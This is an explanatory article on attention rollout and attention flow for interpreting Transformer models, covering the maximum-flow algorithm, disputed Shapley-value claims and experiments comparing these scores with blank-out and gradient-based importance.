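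Rows can be identical without being uniform, although in a decoder model they can only become alike by shifting their weight towards the first token. In the age models, the common row was about eight times as far from uniform after training as before it, so the scores do contain something the models learned. Biccari and colleagues compared the scores with a gradient-based method that estimates each variable's contribution to the prediction. At any given depth, the two methods agreed on average on 50% to 78% of the six most important variables, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Over all 72 variables, though, the rank correlation was close to zero.

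Biccari and colleagues recommend rollout only as a diagnostic of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of predictions. Rollout describes how attention passes between positions but omits the value matrices, the feed-forward blocks and the rescaling of vectors, all of which affect the output. They also note that they ran no interventions, which would be needed to show that the variables rollout ranks highly matter to the model.

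In a network with only attention, the vectors themselves become alike. Dong and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the size of the learned matrices, the vectors converge much faster than ordinary products of attention matrices would suggest, because similar vectors produce similar attention rows, which then mix the vectors even more thoroughly. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) reports a matching pattern in a trained Transformer, where the rows of the product of attention matrices became nearly identical faster than they did with random matrices. In complete Transformers, residual connections and feed-forward blocks counteract the convergence of the vectors.

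A rollout matrix can therefore collapse even when the model's token vectors stay distinct. Rola found a coefficient of 0.0022 for DINOv2-L, a 24-layer model that processes images as a grid of small patches. If rollout described this model correctly, all patches would end up with nearly the same vector. But DINOv2-L's patch vectors differ enough to be used to outline objects and to estimate the depth of a scene point by point. The parts of the model that rollout leaves out or simplifies must keep these vectors distinct. They include the residual connection, whose strength relative to attention DINOv2 learns in training.

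## How does attention flow work, and how does it differ from rollout?

Attention flow uses the same attention graph as rollout, with the same residual adjustment, but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input word's score is the largest amount that could flow through the pipes between that word and the position used to make the prediction. Computing this score is a standard mathematical problem called the maximum flow problem.

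### The maximum flow problem

A flow network consists of nodes connected by one-way pipes, each with a capacity that limits how much can pass through it. Water enters at one node, the source, and leaves at another, the sink. At every other node, the same amount flows out as flows in. The maximum flow is the largest amount that can travel from the source to the sink under these rules.

Abnar and Zuidema leave the choice of algorithm open. One of the simplest is the Edmonds-Karp algorithm, which works in four steps:

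1. Among the pipes with spare capacity, find the path from source to sink that uses the fewest pipes.
2. Send as much along this path as its bottleneck allows, which is the smallest spare capacity on the path.
3. Reduce the spare capacity of each pipe on the path by this amount, but allow later paths to cancel some of the flow.
4. Repeat until no path has any spare capacity.

The algorithm must be able to cancel flow because an early path can block a better combination. Suppose pipes of capacity 1 lead from the source to p and q, from p to r and s, from q only to r, and from r and s to the sink. If the first path runs through p and r, it fills the pipe from r to the sink, and water from q cannot get past r. The algorithm then cancels the flow from p to r and sends it through s instead. Water from q can now use the pipe out of r, which raises the total flow from 1 to 2.

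We can check the result using cuts, which are sets of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the sink. The flow can't exceed the combined capacity of the pipes in any cut, and the maximum flow always equals the smallest of these combined capacities. In the example, the two pipes that leave the source form a cut with a combined capacity of 2, so 2 is the maximum.

### One problem for each input word

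For attention flow, the source is the position where the model reads its answer, and the sink is one input word. The edges run down through the layers, with the residual-adjusted weights as capacities. Every input word needs its own calculation, with that word as the sink. In the example used for rollout, the model has two layers and three positions, a, b and c, and reads its answer at c. These are the paths from c after layer 2 down to each input word:

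| Input word | Path | Capacities | Bottleneck | Flow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c → a → a | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| b | c → a → b | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| | c → b → b | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.10 | |
| c | c → c → c | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For b, the Edmonds-Karp algorithm could first send 0.40 through position a and then 0.10 through position b. After that, the only edge out of c with spare capacity leads to c in the layer below. That position has no connection to b, so the algorithm stops with a total flow of 0.50.

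For the same weights, rollout gave a, b and c scores of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.50. Both methods rank b above a, but flow ties b with c. In this example, flow's ranking of a and b is less sensitive to the size of the residual share, which is disputed. If attention gets 0.19 and the residual connection 0.81, the flow scores are 0.15, 0.19 and 0.81. Flow therefore still ranks b above a, but rollout reverses their order.

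The flow scores sum to 1.40, so they are not shares of a whole. The scores for a and b are each calculated with the full capacity of the edge from c to a available. Dividing each score by 1.40 would make them sum to 1 without changing the ranking. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, warn that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves and cannot be compared between model architectures.

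With two layers, adding up the bottlenecks gives the correct flow score because no two paths to the same word share an edge. With three layers, paths can share an edge, and the sum can be too high. Suppose the model has a third layer and produces its answer at a fourth position, d, which attended only to itself in the first two layers. In layer 3, d has an adjusted weight of 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for c. Both paths to b now begin with the edge from d to c. Their bottlenecks are 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, but the shared edge can carry only 0.3, so the flow score for b is 0.3. Rollout avoids this overcounting because multiplying the weights divides what passes through a shared edge among the paths. It gives b a score of 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084.

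### A proportion or an upper limit

Rollout and flow give different values for how much c gets from b through a. Rollout treats each weight as the proportion passed on, so it multiplies the two weights to get 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. Flow treats each weight as an upper limit on what can pass. Up to 0.45 can pass from b to a, and up to 0.40 from a to c, so c can get up to 0.40 from b by this route.

This best case is possible because a head's learned matrices can pass on one part of a vector and suppress another. What c takes from position a might therefore be mostly information about b. But the attention weights don't show whether this happens, and flow assumes it does for every word. The learned matrices can also enlarge what a position passes on, so a weight is not a true upper limit. Abnar and Zuidema argue that both methods rest on so many simplifications that rollout's strictness doesn't make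 it more accurate, and that flow's looser reading may even help.

The difference grows with depth because every weight below 1 lowers a path's value in rollout, while only the smallest weight limits it in flow. A path of six edges with a weight of 0.5 each has a value of 0.016 in rollout but 0.5 in flow. The methods can also rank paths differently. A path with weights of 0.2, 1 and 1 has a value of 0.2 in both methods, while a path with three weights of 0.5 has a lower value in rollout (0.125) and a higher one in flow (0.5).

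Flow also has a ceiling, which helps to explain why it tends to spread importance over several words. The adjusted weights that CLS gives out in the top layer sum to 1, so no word can score more than 1. A second limit comes from the bottom of the graph, where a word can't receive more than the total of its adjusted weights in layer 1. Suppose the attention matrix shown earlier for "the key to the cabinets" belongs to layer 1 of a six-layer model, and all weights in the five layers above are equal. (Abnar and Zuidema's own model came close to equal weights above layer three.) The scores for CLS would then be:

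| Input | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| key | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| to | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| the | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| cabinets | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The adjusted layer 1 weights sum to 1.64 for "key" and 1.23 for "cabinets", so both get the maximum flow score of 1, although "key" receives much more attention. The other flow scores equal the layer 1 totals for those positions, because the upper layers have so many parallel paths that they don't restrict the flow. Rollout gives the two nouns different scores. It also scores "key" twice as high as the first "the", while flow scores it only 1.2 times as high.

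A cut can determine the scores in real models too. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) computed attention flow for Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder model with 28 layers. Each word's score exactly equalled the total capacity of the last-layer edges that the word could use, so the scores used only that layer's weights, although attention flow is intended to combine all layers.

In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) observed that attention flow tended to spread importance across words in a sentiment classifier. It gave nearly equal scores to all words in "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart" and failed to single out "smart". Their own method computes one flow for all words together, so its ceiling on scores works differently.

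Abnar and Zuidema conclude that attention flow can identify a group of important words but doesn't sharply distinguish between them. Mondal and Jagtap suggest that this broader pattern better reflects redundancy inside the model. The tie between "key" and "cabinets" is a reason to doubt this, because the capacities alone produce it, whether or not the model has any redundant way of reaching its answer.

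### What the published examples show

Abnar and Zuidema illustrate attention flow and rollout with sentences in which a noun could mislead the model. For "the article on NNP large systems", where the model correctly predicts a singular verb, both methods give relatively high scores to "article" and to the misleading "systems". For "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands in for a plural noun, the model gets the verb wrong. Both methods give a relatively high score to NNS, which is not the subject of the missing verb. Abnar and Zuidema think this may explain the error. They find rollout's sharper focus sensible in this second example but less so in the first.

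The second example has some independent support, because replacing the plural noun with a singular one flips the model's decision. The same is true of "article" in the first example. But Abnar and Zuidema did not report a similar test for "systems", so its high score could reflect either a real influence on the model or a flaw in both methods.

In their other two examples, BERT fills in a missing pronoun. For "The author talked to Sara about ___ book", BERT gave "his" a higher probability than "her". Rollout and flow both gave more weight to "author" than to "Sara", which fits the prediction, but raw attention in the last layer did not. For the earlier sentence about Mary and John, only flow fitted the prediction.

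Two sentences are very little evidence that flow is better. A method that picked one of the two people at random would match both predictions one time in four. It is also unclear whether a match means the explanation is right, since BERT could arrive at "his" by attending to "Sara" and ruling her out. A high score for "Sara" would then be correct.

Metzger and colleagues, however, give an example in which attention flow assigned a low score to an influential token. They used a RoBERTa model trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. The model gave "John is a good killer" a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji reduced this to 0.10 and raised the probability of a positive label from 0.01 to 0.59. Attention flow still gave "killer" the highest score of any ordinary token and the emoji a low one. When they computed the flow for each head separately, they found heads with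 a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, so averaging the heads had hidden a strong connection.

One failure like this shows that flow can miss a decisive token, but a single success can't show that it usually finds one, especially when the researchers chose the sentence. Examples are more useful for suggesting what to test, such as whether deleting "systems" would change the model's answer.

### The cost on long texts

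Abnar and Zuidema give attention flow's complexity as O(d²·n⁴) for d layers and n tokens. The graph has about d·n nodes and d·n² edges. Good general algorithms compute one maximum flow in a number of steps that is, at worst, proportional to the product of these, d²·n³. Repeating this for all n input tokens takes d²·n⁴ steps, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the worst-case number of steps by 16. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, the formula gives about 10 trillion steps, compared with 3 million multiplications for one row of rollout.

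The Edmonds-Karp algorithm has an even higher worst-case cost. The documentation of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, gives its running time as proportional to the number of nodes times the square of the number of edges. For all words of a text, that works out to d³·n⁶, so doubling the length multiplies the cost by 64. Actual running times are usually far below such limits, but they are still long:

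- For the ten-word sentence about the dog, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht needed 2.3 seconds for attention flow, 0.15 seconds for rollout and 0.12 seconds for raw attention. Most of the gradient-based methods they tested took about 1.6 seconds.
- Metzger and colleagues computed flow for GPT-2 as it continued a seven-word prompt. The time rose from 1.4 seconds for the first new token to 2.1 seconds for the sixth.
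- For questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, Jin and colleagues estimated about 73 seconds per prompt for flow, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for rollout. None of their prompts was longer than 307 tokens.

The last result weakens the practical case for attention flow. Jin and colleagues also replaced 12 tokens in each prompt, one at a time, and reran the model, which directly measures how much the output depends on each token. From the time of a single run, they calculated that covering every token would take 4.4 seconds per prompt for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A faster flow algorithm could narrow the gap, but running several replacements at once could widen it again. Flow algorithms developed since 2022 run in time almost proportional to the number of edges, yet Azarkhalili and Libbrecht still expect long inputs to require significant computation.

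Much of the computation time for attention flow goes into combining paths that share the capacity of the same edges. Jin and colleagues avoid this by scoring each word by its best path alone, which they can find for all words in one sweep through the layers. Their main score, which adds up the resistance (one divided by the weight) along the path, took 1.3 milliseconds per prompt. A simpler version, the widest path, finds the path whose smallest weight is largest and uses that weight as the score. This is no longer attention flow, and in the three-position example it would give both a and b a score of 0.40.

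Other shortcuts keep the flow calculation but make the graph smaller. *FlowPrune* removes edges with very low attention weights and layers that contribute little to the flow. In tests on LLaMA and on LLaVA, a related model that also processes images, its results closely matched those of the full calculation, including which tokens were influential. Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping some of the inner layers, averaging the weights of several layers into one, or merging the pieces of a word, such as "predict" and "ed", into a single node.

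Averaging layers assumes that heads function similarly in successive layers, and it can remove the information that flow is meant to recover. In the three-position example, averaging the two layers gives c adjusted weights of 0.20 for a, 0.05 for b and 0.75 for itself. Because only one layer remains, these weights are also the flow scores. Before averaging, b scored higher than a, but now its score is a quarter of a's.

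## Does attention flow divide credit fairly among input words?

In the three-position example, the attention flow scores add up to 1.40 because a and b both get credit for the same capacity. The Shapley value is game theory's standard rule for dividing credit when contributions overlap. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow follows this rule, while raw attention and rollout cannot. If they are right, there is a mathematical reason to prefer flow.

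### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in the early 1950s for games in which any group of players, called a coalition, earns some payoff together. In an explanation, the players are usually the input words, and the payoff is something a researcher measures when only the words in the coalition are present.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "a moving and funny film", and the players are "moving" and "funny". The payoff is the rise in the probability of a positive label compared with the same review when both words are blanked out. "Moving" alone raises it by 0.30, "funny" alone by 0.20, and both together by 0.40. What each word adds depends on the order in which they join:

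| Order | "moving" adds | "funny" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "moving" first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "funny" first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

For n players, the calculation averages over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(players before i, together with i) − v(players before i)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of player i, v is the payoff, and the sum runs over the orders. It is the only rule that always meets these four conditions:

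- **Null player:** a word that never changes the payoff of any coalition gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two words that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Additivity:** if a payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, a word's value is the sum of its values for those two.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the payoff of all players together, which is 0.40 in the example.

The first three properties single out the Shapley value only when combined with efficiency, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky present them as enough on their own. Doubled Shapley values would also satisfy those three.

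Exact Shapley values are slow to compute. A text of 20 words has more than a million coalitions, and if the payoff is the model's output, each coalition requires a run of the model. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky hoped attention flow could give exact Shapley values without going through the coalitions.

### The theorem of 2021

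Their first two results are negative, and the first concerns leave-one-out scores such as blank-out. These scores measure only what a word adds when it joins last. In the film review, that gives 0.20 for "moving" and 0.10 for "funny", which leaves 0.10 of the payoff unassigned. If two words play the same role and either one is enough for the model's prediction, both get a leave-one-out score of zero, although their Shapley values are equal and positive.

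The second concerns raw attention. If attention weights were Shapley values, efficiency would require the payoff to be the sum of the weights, and a position's value would be all the attention it receives. But the weights a position gives out always sum to 1, so each attending position would add 1 to any coalition it joined. These positions would then all have the same value, which is a contradiction because some receive more attention than others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say the same argument rules out rollout.

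The positive result covers attention flow when all players come from one layer, such as the input words. A coalition's payoff is the flow that passes through its members. The proof starts from one maximum flow for the whole network, which sends some amount through each word. Positions in the same layer aren't connected to each other, so according to the proof, blocking one word removes only that word's flow. A word therefore adds its own flow to every coalition it joins, and its average contribution over all orders is that amount. If players came from different layers, blocking one could change the flow through another, and the proof would fail.

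Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the payoff, which is the total flow, doesn't show whether the model's prediction is correct. They take it to reflect the model's confidence, but it doesn't do so for a classifier that reads only the CLS vector. The adjusted weights limit the flow out of CLS to 1. That full amount can always reach the words, because splitting it in proportion to the weights, as rollout does, never exceeds any edge's capacity. The total flow is therefore exactly 1 whether the model gives its answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

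### Words compete for the same capacity

Metzger and colleagues objected to the step in which blocking one word leaves the others unaffected. Two words in the same layer can depend on the same edge elsewhere in the network, even if they are not directly connected. In their example, a position attends to two words with a weight of 0.5 each, but only 0.5 can pass between that position and the next layer up. Either word alone can have a flow of 0.5, but their combined flow is also limited to 0.5. The second word's contribution therefore depends on whether the first is already in the coalition. A maximum flow may also give one word 0.5 and the other nothing, which violates symmetry because the two words are interchangeable. Metzger and colleagues stated their objection cautiously because the 2021 paper did not fully specify its network.

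The same thing happens in the three-position example, where a and b share the edge from c to position a, which has a capacity of 0.40. Their separate flows are 0.40 and 0.50, but their joint flow is only 0.50. If we solve the maximum flow problem again for each coalition, a adds 0.40 when it joins before b and nothing when it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.20. b adds 0.50 when it joins before a and 0.10 when it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.30. c has a separate path and always adds 0.50.

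The theorem instead relies on one overall solution, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Any division of the disputed 0.40 between a and b gives the same total:

| Way of scoring | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maximum flow for each word | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| One overall maximum flow | 0 to 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values, with flow solved again for each coalition | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
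| Rollout | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The division of credit depends on details unrelated to the model. All paths in this network have the same length, so the Edmonds-Karp algorithm has to break ties, for example by the order in which a program lists the positions. If it first sends flow through position a to the word a, the scores are 0.40 for a and 0.10 for b. If it first sends the flow through position a to the word b instead, the scores are 0 for a and 0.50 for b, which reverses the ranking of the two words.

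Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that this also happens outside toy examples. They built each network in two equivalent versions, the second with all edges reversed and the source and sink swapped. The total flow was always the same, but the flows on individual edges never fully matched for any combination of text length and number of layers they tried. The word scores differed for every sentence they tested. They concluded that the scores in the 2021 theorem are not well defined.

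This criticism does not apply to attention flow as Abnar and Zuidema proposed it. They calculate each word's score separately, using only the size of the maximum flow, which is the same for every solution. But this also means the theorem is about different scores from theirs. In the table, the Shapley values and the separate flows agree only for c.

The Shapley values are close to rollout here because both methods divide the disputed 0.40 between a and b. The Shapley value splits it evenly, since either word could use all of it, while rollout splits it 0.55 to 0.45, the ratio of the layer 1 weights. The two methods don't agree this well in general. If those weights were 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, rollout would assign 0.18 to a, but the Shapley value of a would still be 0.20.

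### Repairing the theorem

Metzger and colleagues kept the separate flows but redefined a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' separate maximum flows. In the example, the payoff of a and b together is now 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. Each word adds its own score to every coalition it joins, so its score is its Shapley value, and all four conditions hold.

They call this result trivial, and it is, because any list of scores consists of Shapley values if the payoff adds up the scores. For example, we could score each word by its number of letters, which gives 3 for "key" and 8 for "cabinets". If the payoff of a coalition is its total number of letters, these scores satisfy all four conditions but explain nothing about the model. The repair also gives up the connection with the network, because a flow of 0.90 can't reach a and b together when only 0.50 can get through.

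The same construction works for raw attention and rollout, which contradicts the negative half of the 2021 theorem. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke repeat the claim that attention weights cannot be Shapley values in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025). Yet one of their payoffs is a plain sum of scores based on the attention from CLS, and they note that the Shapley formula then returns those scores, apart from scaling.

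Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reached a different answer for raw attention because they treated it differently from attention flow. In their proof for raw attention, they assume that when a position leaves the coalition, the others redistribute the attention they gave it, so that their weights still sum to 1. For attention flow, they keep the solution for the full network even after a word leaves. If they had held the raw weights fixed in the same way, those weights would be Shapley values too.

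The result for leave-one-out scores also has an exception. These scores equal the Shapley values whenever each word adds the same amount no matter which other words are present. This matters less in practice, since words rarely affect a Transformer's output so independently.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht chose another repair, which keeps one overall flow but makes the solution unique. Besides the total flow, their method maximises a small bonus for every edge:

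μ [log f + log(u − f)]

where f is the flow on the edge, u is its capacity, and μ is a small positive number. The bonus falls towards minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, so the method prefers solutions that spread the flow, and only one solution is best. In the three-position example, a would get slightly more than 0.20 and b slightly less than 0.30.

This removes the arbitrary differences between algorithms. But the choice among equally large flows now depends on a mathematical device that makes the answer unique, and nothing in the model favours that choice. The proof that the resulting scores are Shapley values again computes the flow once and defines the payoff as a sum of fixed amounts, so it is as trivial as Metzger and colleagues' proof.

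### What this adds to the case for flow

The guarantees that the Shapley conditions provide depend on the payoff. If the payoff is the model's output, the null player condition guarantees that a word gets zero if it never affects the output, whichever other words are present. If the payoff is flow, the condition only guarantees zero for a word with no flow. Every word in an encoder has some flow, because every attention weight is positive, and a word that never affects the output can still have a high flow score.

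A payoff calculated from attention weights alone contains no information about the label. This also weakens Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's suggestion that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model must have extracted all the token's information about the label before the later layer.

Metzger and colleagues argue that flow is useful in practice even though its Shapley property is trivial. One of their tests resembles a check of the null player condition. They trained a Transformer to find values that make a logical formula true, and gave it "b or (a and not a)". The part in brackets is always false, so only b matters. Flow gave b much more weight than the two occurrences of a, and did so again when the bracketed part came first. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two very short formulas and does not depend on the Shapley property.

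In a broader comparison of payoffs, Eggen and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for BERT's classification of film review sentences with at most 15 tokens. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of each sentence, and measured how much the model's output for the class fell on average. A larger fall means the scores were better at finding influential words.

| Payoff used for the scores | Average fall in output |
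|---|---|
| None (random scores) | 0.074 |
| Sum of attention weights from CLS | 0.132 |
| Sum of the same weights multiplied by their positive gradients | 0.209 |
| The model's output | 0.215 |

The methods in the last three rows all use Shapley values, but the first does much worse than the other two. The gradient-weighted scores do about as well as those based on the model's output, even though their Shapley property is trivial because their payoff is a plain sum. So the property alone is little evidence of faithfulness. The comparison somewhat favours payoffs based on the output, because the test also measures changes in the output.

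The dispute has one practical consequence, for scoring a phrase instead of a single word. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest treating a group of tokens as one player. Adding up the separate flow scores would give a and b a joint score of 0.90 and count the shared edge twice. The network that Metzger and colleagues describe also allows a single maximum flow calculation for a set of words, which gives 0.50 for the pair. For a phrase such as "the cabinets", the joint calculation is better because it at least gives an amount that could pass through the network.

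Solving the flow problem again for every coalition would give genuine Shapley values for total flow, but it would require the exponential number of calculations that the theorem was supposed to avoid. Anyone willing to do that many calculations could instead use the model's output as the payoff and explain the prediction itself.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer attention flow to rollout or raw attention. In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) replaced maximum flow with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links, and wrote that researchers had yet to establish which graph algorithm works best for attention.

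## Do rollout and flow predict which words change the model's output?

The Shapley value doesn't decide between the methods, so the case for rollout and flow depends on experiments. The most direct experiments change the input and check whether the output changes most when the highest-scoring parts change. Abnar and Zuidema ran the original test on their small verb model.

### The test of 2020

For each of 2,000 test sentences, Abnar and Zuidema ranked the tokens by raw attention from CLS, by rollout and by flow. They did this separately for every layer. The raw score for layer 4, for example, uses only that layer's weights, while rollout and flow trace the CLS vector after layer 4 back to the input. They then compared each ranking with blank-out, the change in the probability of the correct verb number when an unknown-word token replaces a word. These are the average Spearman correlations,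 with the spread between sentences after the ± sign:

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 ± 0.27 | 0.32 ± 0.26 | 0.32 ± 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.10 ± 0.43 | 0.38 ± 0.27 | 0.44 ± 0.29 |
| 3 | -0.11 ± 0.49 | 0.51 ± 0.26 | 0.70 ± 0.25 |
| 4 | -0.09 ± 0.52 | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 0.70 ± 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.20 ± 0.45 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.71 ± 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.29 ± 0.39 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.70 ± 0.22 |

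They repeated the comparison with gradient-based saliency:

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 ± 0.33 | 0.22 ± 0.31 | 0.22 ± 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.16 ± 0.38 | 0.27 ± 0.32 | 0.31 ± 0.34 |
| 3 | -0.06 ± 0.42 | 0.39 ± 0.32 | 0.54 ± 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.00 ± 0.47 | 0.47 ± 0.32 | 0.61 ± 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.24 ± 0.40 | 0.53 ± 0.32 | 0.60 ± 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.46 ± 0.35 | 0.54 ± 0.31 | 0.61 ± 0.28 |

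In the final layer, rollout and flow raise the average correlation with blank-out to about 0.70, from 0.29 for raw attention. Over 2,000 sentences, a gap this large can't be due to chance. The spread across sentences also shrinks, from 0.39 to 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow, which matters when explaining a single prediction. If the correlations roughly follow a bell curve, last-layer raw attention correlates negatively with blank-out in almost a quarter of the sentences.

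The gains with gradients are smaller, from 0.46 to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout. In the final layer, this is true only for gradients, since the two methods score nearly the same on blank-out. But flow's blank-out score rises earlier, reaching 0.70 by layer 3, where rollout's is still 0.51.

However, the last layer's raw attention is a weak baseline. Its weights are almost uniform in this model, so its ranking depends on tiny differences. The first layer is a much stronger baseline, with correlations of 0.69 for blank-out and 0.53 for gradients. Final-layer rollout is only 0.02 and 0.01 higher, and flow is clearly higher only for gradients. Someone who looked at only the first of the six layers would have learned almost as much about which words change the output. The test therefore shows that rollout and flow largely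 correct for the effect of mixing on the upper layers' weights, but it gives much less reason to think that those weights add anything to first-layer attention.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.70 is due to the task. A verb's number usually depends on a noun, so a method that ranked nouns above all other words might do well too. Abnar and Zuidema did not include such a baseline.

### How much depends on CLS

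The first row of each table, for layer 1, is puzzling. Rollout and flow have no earlier layers to combine there, so they only halve the raw weights and add 0.5 to the weight that CLS gives itself. This moves CLS to the top of the ranking and keeps the words in the same order, yet the correlation with blank-out falls from 0.69 to 0.32.

The drop in the table is probably due to including CLS, a token that doesn't represent a word. In a short text, one misplaced token can lower the correlation by about this much. For example, if two identical rankings of 15 tokens both put CLS last, moving it to the top of one ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.625.

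CLS keeps part of its rollout score through the residual connection alone. This part halves with each layer, from 0.5 after layer 1 to about 0.016 after layer 6, so CLS can fall back down the ranking. Part of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 probably comes from this rather than from a better ordering of the words.

The CLS token could also affect the comparison with raw attention. If the attention weight from CLS to itself is large in layer 6, this alone would lower the raw correlation there and make the advantage of rollout and flow look bigger than it is for actual words. Leaving CLS out of all the rankings would show whether this happens.

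### Weaker results on DistilBERT

Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers. The model had to decide whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. This time they used 100 sentences and only gradients as the reference signal:

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 ± 0.21 | 0.11 ± 0.19 | 0.11 ± 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.09 ± 0.21 | 0.12 ± 0.21 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |
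| 5 | 0.08 ± 0.20 | 0.13 ± 0.21 | 0.12 ± 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.09 ± 0.21 | 0.13 ± 0.20 | 0.14 ± 0.21 |

Abnar and Zuidema note that all three methods do badly here, but rollout and flow still do slightly better than raw attention. But with 100 sentences and a spread of 0.21, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so differences of 0.04 and 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The spread is about what random rankings of 24 tokens would produce. For a single review, none of the three methods would be much help in predicting the gradients.

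In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested DistilBERT more broadly. They trained it on two sets of film reviews and three sets of sentence pairs, and compared rollout with five other ways of scoring words. One was LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. The other four were gradient-based or closely related methods. They included Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values for those two inputs.

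Rollout's average rank correlations (Kendall's tau) with these methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. Flow's ranged from 0.02 to 0.24, excluding the longer reviews, for which flow took too long to compute. Over the four datasets that both methods covered, rollout averaged 0.16 and flow 0.13, so flow's lead on gradients in the verb model did not reappear. Neely and colleagues did not report raw attention for DistilBERT, so their results can't show whether combining the layers helped.

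Rollout's low agreement with other methods is weak evidence against it, because those methods hardly agreed with each other either. On all five datasets, rollout agreed with DeepLIFT more than Integrated Gradients did. In one review, nearly all methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average correlation between them was 0.01, because the correlation depends just as much on how they ranked the unimportant words.

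In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues therefore want researchers to stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other explanations. They call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and also find it in the 2020 test. They propose asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition. But human judgement measures only plausibility, so it can't replace a test of what the model responds to.

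Rollout may be of little use in larger language models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) plotted rollout for two texts in six models, including BERT and RoBERTa. The scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for both texts. Scores that hardly change between texts can't show which words matter in each. Two texts are a small sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, it would help explain why rollout did so much better in the verb model than in DistilBERT.

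### What blank-out and gradients miss

A low correlation can also come from a flaw in the reference signal. Like other leave-one-out scores, blank-out misses words that make each other redundant. In "these keys to the cabinet", it gives zero to both "these" and "keys" if either one is enough for the model to predict a plural verb. An attention method that correctly ranked both words at the top would then correlate less well with blank-out. This may be common in practice, since Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point to evidence that BERT is redundant enough to work with some vectors missing.

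Blanking out a word also creates a new input, so the change in the output partly reflects how the model processes the altered phrase. For example, replacing "key" in "the key to the cabinets" leaves "cabinets" as the only recognisable noun, and the model may then treat it as the subject.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example in which someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. The training data never contained this token, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the model's random initial weights. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first model gives the mask token 0.90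 and the second gives it 0.30, the importance of "good" is 0.05 in the first and 0.65 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

A constant error of this kind wouldn't change the ranking of the words in a sentence. But in a longer text, the effect of a strange token can vary with its position and its neighbours. Hase and colleagues suggest training the model on incomplete inputs too. They added a copy of each training text with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets. This training makes blank-out more meaningful for the new model, but it doesn't help explain a model already trained in the usual way.

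Gradients avoid damaged inputs because they describe only tiny changes to a word's vector. But these changes don't correspond to any real edit of the text, since no word is almost but not quite "key". Saturation is also a problem, although it doesn't always affect rankings. If a model with two possible answers is almost certain of one, all words' gradients shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Saturation inside the network can affect some words more than others, which can change the order.

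The results also depend on what the researcher holds fixed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when they computed gradients, so their gradients left out any effect a word has by changing those weights.

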